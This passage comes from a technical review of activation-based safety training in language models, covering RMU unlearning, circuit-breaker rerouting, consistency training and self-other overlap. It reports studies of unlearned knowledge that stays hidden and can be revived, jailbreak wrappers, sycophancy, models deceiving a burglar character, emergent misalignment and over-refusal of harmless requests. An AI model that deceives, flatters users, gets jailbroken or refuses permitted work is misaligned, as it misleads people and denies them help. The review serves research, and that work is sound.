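|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.44 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Filtering alone made the models somewhat worse at biology, because it also removed some biology from the training text. RMU made this decline at least roughly twice as large at every model size. In the largest model, it added 0.69 to the loss, making the tokens of correct biology answers about half as probable, on a geometric average, as after filtering alone. DETER was only slightly more selective than RMU in the smallest model but about four times as selective in the largest.

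The settings explain part of this difference. Glarou and Jaggi chose the RMU version whose effect was hardest to undo among those that kept the model's other abilities broadly comparable. For the largest model, they used a target five times as long as the average activation and a retain weight α of only 1, compared with 125 for the smallest. A gentler setting might have preserved more biology knowledge, but RMU also damaged it in the smallest model, where α was much larger. They trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

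The paper also reports that suppressing a subset of the medical documents made the models worse at medicine in general, including on medical text from other sources. This was intended, because the subset was meant to represent the whole subject, but the loss in biology was a side effect.

A broad test would again have missed most of the damage. In the largest model, RMU and DETER both added 0.16 to the loss on general-knowledge questions, but they added 1.13 and 0.59 respectively on biology. Two DETER runs gave a more extreme example. They differed mainly in whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running record of past gradients. Both runs raised the loss on general text by 0.09, but the loss on biology papers rose by 2.02 with separate records and by 54.10 with a shared one, which amounts to complete failure. Neither run used an activation penalty, so keeping the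 general loss steady doesn't guarantee that neighbouring subjects are safe, whichever part of the model a developer penalises.

RMU damaged the model's biology knowledge more than DETER did, and its effect was also easier to undo. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict medical text took about 1.5 times as much further training after RMU as after filtering alone, and about 20 times as much after DETER.

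### Knowledge that is hidden but not removed

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, which makes these side effects harder to accept. They examined publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material. For each model, they compared individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a layer, with the same neurons in the original model.

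According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual multiple-choice test. When the researchers scored the same questions in a different way, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning. The methods with the most convincing scores on the usual test seemed to depend on a backdoor-like mechanism, in which text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal calculations. This mechanism is close to what RMU's forget loss trains a model to do, and to the 2025 account of harmless questions containing a trigger word.

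新智元 lists CUT among the methods tested. CUT was also the name of RMU's first version, so the tests probably included a close relative of RMU. The title of *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* makes a similar claim about RMU itself. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a related result from a controlled study, in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information but other questions suggested otherwise.

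Li and colleagues concluded that RMU did more than mask the information, because linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than guessing on WMDP questions at every layer. But the forget loss pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same vector. Nearly identical activations carry little information about which question the model is reading, so a probe could fail even if the weights still stored the facts. Because RMU changes only three layers, Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

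Hiding knowledge can still be useful. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that a company runs on its own computers, where users see the answers but can't alter the weights. A model there that can't use its knowledge of weapons may be nearly as safe as one that has lost it, as long as nobody finds a way around the disruption. They say that RMU does not solve the problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

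If RMU mostly prevents later layers from using what they store, the virology knowledge lost as a side effect may also still be in the weights, and a more selective trigger could make it available again without retraining the model on the subject. In these studies, researchers looked only for hidden hazardous knowledge, so no test shows whether knowledge of neighbouring subjects was erased or just made inaccessible. The low virology scores therefore establish only that the models could no longer answer the questions, which is the same loss for an ordinary user in either case.

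## Rerouting the activations behind harmful answers

Representation rerouting, a method related to RMU, disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce a harmful answer on any subject, such as a threat or a fraudulent email. The first rerouted models kept nearly all their benchmark scores. In later tests, rerouted models often refused harmless requests that only sound dangerous (over-refusal) or answered them with broken text. How often this happens depends on how strongly the training disrupts the activations and on whether the retain data include such requests.

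### The similarity penalty

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared the method to a circuit breaker because it interrupts a harmful answer while the model is writing it. They had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers, then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a loss that has two terms:

L = a·L_reroute + b·L_retain

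L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖ on text the model should handle as before

As in RMU's loss, h comes from the model in training and h₀ from the original. Suppose h₀ is (3, 4) for a token in a harmful answer. The table shows the rerouting loss for five possible values of h.

| h | Cosine with h₀ | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
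| (10, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The loss depends only on the direction of h, so doubling its length has no effect. The loss reaches zero once h is at right angles to h₀, and stays at zero if h turns further away. In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions are at right angles to h₀, and the loss is zero for all of them. RMU, by contrast, pushes all hazardous activations towards one long vector. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss on Mistral, the model gave fewer harmful answers than with rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%) but scored lower for written conversation on MT-Bench (7.1 against 7.5). On Llama, training with RMU's loss failed to converge.

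The weights a and b change during training. At step t of T,

a = α(1 − t/2T)

b = α·t/2T

For Llama, α was 10 and T was 150, so training starts with a = 10 and b = 0, reaches 7.5 and 2.5 halfway, and ends with both at 5. Halfway through, lowering the cosine on harmful text by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.75, enough to offset moving the retained activations by up to 0.3. By the end, the same change reduces the loss by only 0.5, enough to offset a movement of 0.1. The schedule disrupts the harmful activations first and then puts increasing weight on repairing the others.

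The retain data consisted of ordinary conversations and XSTest, a small set of hand-written requests for testing over-refusal. For Llama, it also included examples of the model refusing harmful requests. Without these examples, Llama gave fewer harmful answers, but its MT-Bench score was 7.7 instead of 8.0.

### The scores in 2024

On average across a range of tests, Mistral went from answering 77% of harmful requests to 10%, and Llama from 38% to 4%. The side effects looked very small.

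| Test | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| MMLU | 59.1% → 58.9% | 65.6% → 65.0% |
| GSM8K | 42.9% → 44.1% | 78.6% → 78.5% |
| HellaSwag | 84.8% → 82.6% | 78.6% → 76.8% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 65.4% → 65.4% | 68.8% → 68.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The largest drop was about 2 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Small gains on other tests cancelled out this drop in Mistral's average.

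The last row comes from 500 non-toxic English requests that users had sent to GPT-4. Llama refused about 31 of them after rerouting, compared with 11 before. Zou and colleagues also counted replies with unusually high perplexity as refusals, so these figures should include broken text. They noted that Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests (about 103). But most requests to a chatbot don't sound dangerous, so this test provides little evidence about harmless requests that do, which are the most likely to be affected.

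### Refusing requests that sound dangerous

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, measured over-refusal on four sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. People wrote two of the sets, XSTest and OKTest, and language models generated the other two, OR-Bench and PHTest. They rerouted three models with Zou and colleagues' harmful data, which consist of single requests, and then again with the same data plus conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. Each cell of the table gives the average share of harmless requests refused across the four sets, followed by the average share of harmful conversations, from three further tests, in which the model gave a harmful answer.

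| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% / 39% | 12% / 53% | 8% / 59% |
| Rerouting, single requests | 17% / 20% | 24% / 31% | 12% / 35% |
| Rerouting, with conversations added | 35% / 9% | 46% / 13% | 31% / 11% |

With the original kind of data, over-refusal roughly doubled on Llama and Mistral. Adding the conversations made the models much safer but increased over-refusal again, by a factor of nearly two or more. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.7% and its GSM8K score from 79.1% to 78.5%, while its score on a programming test rose slightly. The true rise in over-refusal may be larger, because Lu and colleagues say they otherwise kept Zou and colleagues' data settings, which would put XSTest in the retain data.

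The most extreme result was on Qwen2.5-14B, where average over-refusal rose from 5% to 48% while MMLU fell by less than half a point. This result needs some caution because the paper gives identical XSTest and OKTest figures for a different training method on that model, which could be a copying error.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, repeated the comparison with PHTest, FalseReject and a harder part of OR-Bench. Rerouting raised average over-refusal from 14% to 37% on Mistral, but only from 40% to 45% on Llama, which already refused many of these requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal stayed at about 15%, but rerouting had barely worked on that model, lowering harmful answers only from 18% to 17%. Lu and colleagues also found that rerouting hardly changed over-refusal or compliance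 with harmful requests in a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A low over-refusal rate can therefore mean just that the training had little effect.

Over-refusal also occurs in models trained without activation penalties. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models on written refusals, average over-refusal was 37%, 46% and 47%, as high as with rerouting or higher. Preference training (DPO) gave 27%, 30% and 23%, but was less effective against harmful conversations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that rerouted versions of four models refused fewer harmless requests than versions given refusal training. The gap was wide for Llama 3 (16.5% against 39.5%) and narrow for Gemma-7B (16.5% against 20%). These comparisons between treatments don't measure how much over-refusal rerouting added, but they suggest that developers wouldn't avoid the problem by training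 on the model's text instead of its activations.

### Broken text that a refusal count misses

A rerouted model can also fail a harmless request without refusing it. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that 77.1% of rerouted Llama-3-8B's replies to harmless OR-Bench requests were gibberish, as were 22.1% of rerouted Mistral-7B's. Llama's MT-Bench score had fallen by only 0.18 and its MMLU score by 1.6 points, and Mistral's scores had changed even less.

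Rerouted Llama's refusal rate on these requests fell by 48.6 points, but most of its replies became nonsense. Counting refusals alone would have made this look like a big improvement. If no reply counted as both a refusal and nonsense, and the original model wrote no nonsense, the share of requests without a usable answer rose by about 28 points.

Zhang and colleagues found a different result on the hard OR-Bench requests, where Llama's refusal rate rose from 65% to 74% after rerouting. They used another language model to label the replies, and the two results would be easier to reconcile if that model labelled broken text as refusal. The teams also trained their models separately, so the models may have differed. Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which is some reason to want someone else to replicate the 77% figure. Either way, a measure of over-refusal should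 count the harmless requests that get a useful answer, not the ones that get an apology.

Broken text is a predictable outcome of this loss. Zou and colleagues wanted harmful activations to end up in "incoherent or refusal representations", and they describe models that begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless output. That is the intended result when someone asks for a bomb recipe. When a harmless request triggers the same disruption, the rerouting loss, like Libon and colleagues' probe loss, hasn't trained the model to give a better reply.

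### Why harmless requests get rerouted

The rerouting loss covers the tokens of the user's request as well as the answer, so a harmless request worded like a harmful one can trigger the disruption before the model starts to answer.

Extending the earlier example shows how. Suppose the model learns to rotate the part of any activation that lies along (3, 4) so that it points along (4, −3). The harmful activation (3, 4) becomes (4, −3), and its rerouting loss drops to zero. An activation of (−4, 3), from a request about gardening, has no part along (3, 4) and is unchanged. But a question about how methamphetamine damages the body might produce (4, 3), whose cosine with the harmful activation is 0.96. The same rule turns it into (4.96, −3.72), which has a cosine of only 0.28 with its old value. The loss doesn't penalise this change unless the retain data includes such questions.

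If they are, the retain loss is large. The harmless activation has moved a distance of 6.8, which would add 2.5 × 6.8 = 17 to the total loss halfway through Llama's training, while rerouting the harmful activation lowers it by at most 7.5. The model would then have to learn some other feature that separates the two requests.

Experiments on unrerouted models support the first part of this account. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on three models to separate malicious requests from plainly harmless ones. The probes did this with high accuracy, but they classed most of 100 harmless requests from OR-Bench as malicious. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the harmless requests most likely to be refused lie close to the harmful region of activation space.

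These probes were trained only on clear cases and may have learned to detect alarming vocabulary. The model itself may still be able to distinguish borderline requests from harmful ones, even though the probes make mistakes. If it couldn't, no choice of retain data would help, but the results below suggest that retain data do help.

### Drawing the boundary more finely

Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, taken from a large OR-Bench collection, and added the pairs to the retain data. They then added a third loss term, which pushes the activations for refusals towards right angles with those for helpful answers to borderline requests. The table continues from the last row of the earlier one, again with harmless requests refused listed first and harmful answers second.

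| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting, with conversations added | 35% / 9% | 46% / 13% | 31% / 11% |
| Borderline retain data added | 20% / 9% | 28% / 19% | 19% / 13% |
| Separation term also added | 15% / 9% | 20% / 15% | 12% / 14% |

Together the two changes removed most of the added over-refusal and let through a few more harmful answers on Mistral and Qwen. The retain data alone had mixed effects. On Qwen, refusals fell from 34% to 6% on OR-Bench, which has the same origin as the added examples, but rose slightly on the hand-written OKTest. On Mistral, harmful answers in one test rose from 11.5% of conversations to 30%, and adding the separation term brought them down to 13.5%. Lu and colleagues found that without this term, adding more borderline examples eventually stopped rerouting from reducing harmful answers at all. The number of examples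 they settled on ranged from 50 for Qwen2.5-14B to 500 for Llama, so a developer would have to tune it for each model.

Zhang and colleagues changed the rerouting loss itself. They gave each harmful example a weight that shrinks as its activation gets closer to the average for borderline requests:

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity to that average, and τ sets how much the weights differ. With τ = 0.5, two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 get weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The team also changed the retain examples so that each refusal came after the start of a harmful answer, to discourage the model from refusing before it had enough context.

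With the weighting, average over-refusal was 25% on Llama, compared with 45% for ordinary rerouting and 40% for the untouched model. On Mistral it was 21%, compared with 37%. Harmful answers rose from 7.5% to 8.6% on Llama and from 9% to 12% on Mistral. These averages probably understate the increase for some requests, because the weighting trains the model least on harmful requests that look most like harmless ones.

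Extra loss terms don't reliably help. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes a training method that makes harmful activations lie closer to each other than to harmless ones, and vice versa. When Wertheizer and colleagues tested this method, Llama produced gibberish on 28% of harmless OR-Bench requests and Mistral on 34%. Mistral's MMLU score also fell by 32 points. Failures this large may come from poorly chosen settings.

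*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), which adds further terms to rerouting, reports that the method preserved usability on models including Gemma2 2B and Qwen2.5 14B. Zhang and colleagues measured its average over-refusal at 65% to 81% on their three models. The two studies used different models and test sets, but the gap is too wide for a developer to rely on a method's original evaluation.

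Wertheizer and colleagues' own method, AnchorRep, makes a model's activations on harmful requests less similar to those of a different, frozen model. Its retain loss weights ordinary and borderline text five times as much as harmful text, and a KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs on ordinary and borderline text. None of the five models they trained wrote gibberish in response to harmless requests, and refusals on OR-Bench rose by at most 6.2 points. The borderline training examples came from XSTest, so the OR-Bench result is better evidence of generalisation than a result on XSTest would be.

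The result depends heavily on the weight of the similarity penalty. On Mistral, refusals of harmless requests rose by 4 points at the chosen weight of 0.7, by 76 points at 0.18 and by 49 points at 1.4, where MT-Bench also fell by 2.34. With no similarity penalty, these refusals rose by 32 points, because another term in the loss was pushing activations towards refusal. Harmful answers were close to zero at all four settings, so a developer who tuned the weight on safety tests alone could easily have picked one that made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

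## Penalising the difference between two activation patterns

Rerouting and probe penalties both need someone to mark which activations are bad. A developer can avoid this by choosing two activations that ought to be the same and penalising the distance between them:

L = ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The effects of this loss depend on which activations the developer pairs, and on whether one of them stays fixed while the other changes. The loss has no term for harm or dishonesty. Three methods based on penalising the difference between activations had very different side effects.

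### The same question with and without a misleading cue

A model may answer a factual question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer if the user mentions liking it. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy as a failure of consistency. The model already handles the plain question well, so training only has to make it behave the same way when the user adds an opinion. The paper applies the same idea to jailbreaks, which are wrappers such as role-play that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

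They first checked whether matching activations would help the model resist a misleading hint. While Gemma 2 2B read a question with such a hint, they overwrote its activations at every layer with those from the same question without the hint. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised this to only 65%.

Activation consistency training (ACT) builds this replacement into the weights:

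L = average of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖² over all layers and shared tokens

The target h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. The loss compares activations only at the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, usually the question, because matching at every position made training unstable. The loss covers only the prompt, so training uses no correct answers.

The main risk is that ACT teaches the model to ignore everything the wrapper added, including anything useful. Suppose three entries of an activation record the question, the user's favourite answer and the tone the user wants. The wrapped prompt gives (5, 3, 2) and the plain one gives (5, 0, 0). The squared distance is 9 + 4 = 13, and training can bring it to zero only by removing both the opinion and the tone. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their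 tests were not exhaustive. Testing on questions that depend on an opening remark, such as a patient's medical history, would be a good check.

For comparison, the team also trained on outputs with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The original model answers the plain prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of misleading questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, and the second is its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

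| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally on the Gemma models. The figures Irpan and colleagues report don't support their statement that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU. ACT lowered MMLU by 2.4 points on Gemma 2 2B and 2.5 points on Gemini, both more than sampling error would explain. BCT lowered it only on Gemini, by 1.2 points. On Gemini, ACT improved the sycophancy score by only 0.7 points, and the team's combined score for sycophancy and MMLU was lower than the untrained model's.

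ACT also raised Gemma 3 27B's MMLU score by about 2 points, which is odd because the method never shows the model an answer. The training prompts were multiple-choice questions, so the model may have got better at the format. For each method, the team reported the best run from a sweep over learning rates, ranked by a score that included MMLU accuracy. A developer who tuned for sycophancy alone might therefore lose more MMLU accuracy.

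### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

For jailbreaks, the team trained on requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The next table gives the share of jailbreaks that worked and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered, each averaged over two tests.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
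| Gemma 2 2B | 47% / 83% | 19% / 82% | 9% / 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% / 84% | 19% / 85% | 10% / 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% / 94% | 58% / 95% | 27% / 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% / 95% | 48% / 97% | 15% / 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% / 94% | 38% / 88% | 6% / 76% |

ACT hardly changed the share of harmless requests that the Gemma models answered, whereas BCT lowered that share on every model, including by 18 points on Gemini. But ACT stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues mention that some milder BCT settings on Gemini also reduced helpfulness less, so part of ACT's advantage may come from its weaker effect on the model. Gemma 2 27B provides the best evidence that ACT can stop jailbreaks with little loss of helpfulness. After ACT training, it blocked two thirds of the jailbreaks that had worked and answered slightly more harmless requests than before.

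The two tests of harmless requests were small, with 86 and 105 prompts. Gemini's 8-point fall under ACT on the 86-prompt test amounts to seven prompts, which could be chance. The grading also recorded only whether the model refused, so it would have missed the broken text that rerouted models sometimes write.

ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. Training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart even though the answers became more consistent, so consistent behaviour does not require matching activations. ACT brought the activations together but barely raised the probability of the answers that BCT trains towards. On Gemini, using both losses against jailbreaks gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

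### The model and Bob

ACT compares two versions of one question, which the model should treat alike. A year earlier, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, matched activations on prompts about the model with activations on prompts about someone else, and it is less clear that a model should treat those alike. Research on empathy had suggested to them that deceiving people depends on representing them differently from oneself, so more overlap between the two sets of activations might make a model more honest.

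One training prompt told the model that it had the goal of stealing an item, and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The matching prompt said that Bob had the goal, and asked which room the model would suggest to Bob. The loss was the mean squared difference between the two activations at one layer, taken from the attention module, which moves information between tokens:

L = mean of (h(self) − h(other))²

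Both activations come from the model being trained, so neither is a fixed target. The loss would also be zero if both became the same meaningless vector, and the language-model runs had no retain loss or KL penalty to discourage this.

In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Bob asks the model which of two rooms the object is in, and naming the wrong one counts as deception. The team also used MT-Bench and Perspectives, a short test of whether the model can still identify where Bob thinks an object is. Results after training are averaged over five runs.

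| Model | Deceptive answers | MT-Bench | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.6% → 17.3% | 7.26 → 7.30 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% → 9.4% | 8.81 → 8.40 | 100% → 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% → 2.7% | 8.96 → 8.50 | 100% → 95.2% |

Carauleanu and colleagues describe the effect on capabilities as small, but their two larger models lost 0.41 and 0.46 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.05 to 0.23 for the models in the original RMU and rerouting papers. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a penalty that doesn't specify a forbidden concept evidently did not guarantee a smaller drop in capabilities.

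One objection is that a useful model has to distinguish itself from others. A tutor knows the answer to an exercise and has to remember that the student doesn't. An assistant that books a flight should follow the traveller's preferences and not any of its own. If training merges the model's representations of itself and others, the model could lose this ability along with its tendency to deceive.

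Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they want to reduce only the unnecessary distinctions. In the language models they adjusted a single layer, using prompts about one kind of situation. They also trained small game-playing agents, one of which had learned to lure another into a trap, and there they added a second term to the loss:

L = mean squared difference of activations + mean squared difference between the agent's velocity and the original agent's

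The second term works rather like a KL penalty. The trained agent moved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. The team expects larger language-model experiments to include a similar term.

They also cite the Perspectives scores as evidence that the distinction survived. But the Perspectives prompt states which room Bob explored and that Bob mentioned seeing the object there, so a model can answer by finding the right sentence. Only CalmeRys lost accuracy, and it also had the largest proportional fall in the distance between its "self" and "other" activations. The objection predicts this pattern, though with three models it may be a coincidence.

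The deception test can't rule out confusion either. After training, Mistral correctly told Bob that the espresso machine was in the dining room, then explained that the plastic fork in the bedroom was "a decoy to mislead others". A model that confused Bob's situation with its own would also name the dining room, since that is the room it would choose for itself. A better test would have Bob ask for the plastic fork, because an honest model would send him to the bedroom, while a confused one might still name the dining room.

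The results also varied with the scenario. In a treasure hunt that the training prompts did not cover, deception fell from about 100% to zero on the two larger models and stayed at 99.7% on Mistral. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives quite different figures for Mistral in the main test, where deception fell from 95.2% to 15.9%. The starting rate seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

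Independent tests of self-other overlap are hard to find, and the original models are now old. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which is partly inspired by the method, calls it mainly intuition-driven and points out that it depends on correctly locating the representations of self and other. This criticism of the loss above is fair, because changing "you" to "Bob" changes the grammar and the character's name as well as whose goal it is, and the loss penalises all of these differences.

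### Staying near the original model while learning a new task

A developer can also run the same text through the model being trained and the original model, and penalise the difference between their activations to stop fine-tuning from changing the model more than it should. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A penalty that keeps the model close to the original might also prevent it from learning what the customer wants.

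The feature-distance penalty, known as LDIFS, is

L = L_task + λ‖h − h₀‖²

where h joins the activations from every fifth layer and every token. This is the formula of a retain loss, but RMU applies its retain loss to ordinary text, whereas LDIFS applies it to the text of the new task, where the activations may have to change. The team compared it with an ordinary KL penalty, also weighted by λ and applied to the same text.

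They used λ = 1 for LDIFS and λ = 0.1 for KL, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. To test learning, they made up arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. For example, if + and × swap, 4 + 2 is 8. They also used questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The first two rows below are averages over four sets of bad training examples, on code, law, medicine and security.

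| Test | Original model | No penalty | LDIFS | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies, general questions | 0.1% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Misaligned replies, trained subject | 1.3% | 35.7% | 36.0% | 19.2% |
| Arithmetic, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 36.0% | 48.2% |
| Arithmetic, + and × swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Arithmetic, − and ÷ also swapped | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 1.0% |
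| Arithmetic, all four symbols rotated | 0% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 39.5% | 44.6% |

LDIFS did not hinder learning, except perhaps slightly on Faroese, where the 2-point gap comes from single runs. It also did not reduce emergent misalignment. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 barely changed any score on the four bad datasets. The penalty was probably too weak to have much effect, since the model could hardly have learned to answer the scrambled arithmetic if its activations had been kept from changing much. RMU's retain loss shows that penalising the same kind of distance can restrain a model when the weight is high enough. Kaczér and colleagues tried nothing above λ = 1, so their result doesn't show what side effects an effective feature-distance penalty would have.

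The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misaligned replies to general questions, but the model learned only about half as much of the behaviour in its training examples. That behaviour was bad in this case, but the penalty could also limit how well a model learns a customer's harmless task. On the scrambled arithmetic, the penalised model learned nothing, and its scores were identical to the original model's.

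Such a complete failure is surprising at λ = 0.1. If the original model gives the correct new answer a probability of q, learning that answer perfectly lowers the task loss by ln(1/q). It raises the KL divergence by the same amount, but the penalty adds only a tenth of that increase to the loss. With the divergence taken in the opposite direction, the best compromise would still give the correct token a probability of about 91%. If both terms are averaged over the same tokens, learning the answer should easily have lowered the total loss. Perhaps the code scaled the terms differently, or the training run was too short. λ = 0.1 may not have the same effect in other developers' set-ups.

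The KL penalty did no harm on Faroese, although the original model scored zero there as well. The answers to the Faroese questions are passages copied from a given text, so the model mostly had to apply a skill it already had. The scrambled arithmetic required it to give answers it had previously learned were wrong. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks require this.

When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on school maths by reinforcement learning, increasing the weight of the KL penalty lowered its accuracy on held-out problems. Accuracy was 66% before training and 91% after training without a penalty. With penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it was 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left the model slightly worse than before training. These figures are averages over three runs. The experiment did not include LDIFS.

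### The cost at equal effect

Matching should disrupt the model less than pushing activations away from a concept. ACT's target is an activation that the original model produced for almost the same text, so later layers can already process it. RMU and rerouting can push activations to values that those layers have never processed. Consistent with this, rerouting roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests on Llama and Mistral in Lu and colleagues' tests, whereas ACT left them almost unchanged on the Gemma models.

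The advantage depends on the pair, however, and should be largest when the two inputs differ only in something the model ought to ignore and one of the two activation patterns stays fixed. Self-other overlap met neither condition and lowered MT-Bench scores more than rerouting did. ACT met both, but in two of its five models it still lowered MMLU scores more than rerouting did in Zou and colleagues' original tests.

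None of these studies compared matching and pushing away on one model at the same level of effect, so it is still unclear which generally has milder side effects. A developer could find out for a particular model by training one copy with ACT and another with rerouting, adjusting the penalty weights until both block the same share of jailbreaks. The comparison should then cover MMLU, the quality of answers to harmless requests, and questions in which the opening remark matters, which ACT is more likely to fail on.

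## Using internal signals without penalising the trained model's own activations

The penalties described so far, including the matching losses, all work by changing the trained model's own activations. A developer can also use an internal signal without putting those activations in the loss. Wehner and Fritz did this by ranking preference pairs with a probe. The Countdown design that multiplied a probe's score by a true checker's is a looser example. Other developers have read the signal from a different model, hidden a concept from the model during training, or used a detector to decide which weights an example may change. These methods mostly preserved general capabilities, but they all still depend on a detector that makes mistakes.

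### A probe inside the reward model

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. People may prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favour sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to correct this by fitting a sycophancy probe to the reward model's activations and subtracting the probe's score:

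R̂ = R − λS

R is the reward model's original score for an answer, and S is the probe's score. The probe used a sigmoid only during training, so S has no upper or lower limit. Answers that look independent get a negative S, which increases their reward.

In one set of the probe's training examples, the user gave an opinion and any agreement counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on that set gave a high score to all agreement, even with the statement that the Earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with a right answer, where agreeing with a correct user did not count as sycophantic. The full training data contained about 400 examples.

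To set λ, they had the chat model OpenChat-3.5 write 32 comments on each poem in a set, and measured how much R and S varied between comments on the same poem. They chose λ so that, on average, the standard deviation of λS was 0.75 times that of R. For example, if the standard deviation averages 2 for R and 3 for S, λ is 0.5. This gives the original reward more weight than the sycophancy score, whatever units the two use.

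In the main test, OpenChat wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the comment with the highest R̂ was selected. The user said they liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive with each stated opinion than with none, and the gap between the rates for liking and disliking measured sycophancy. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing by R alone widened the gap as the number of comments grew, while choosing by R̂ narrowed it.

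OpenChat's weights never changed, so the study could not have shown training damage. Papadatos and Freedman also did not measure whether the chosen comments were still useful, and left the trade-off with performance to future work. As a rough estimate, if R and S are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between R̂ and R is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8, so choosing by R̂ keeps about 80% of the gain in R from choosing by R. It keeps less if R moderately favours sycophantic answers, as UltraRM seems to, though in that case part of the lost reward was for flattery.

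### Reward probes on a frozen copy

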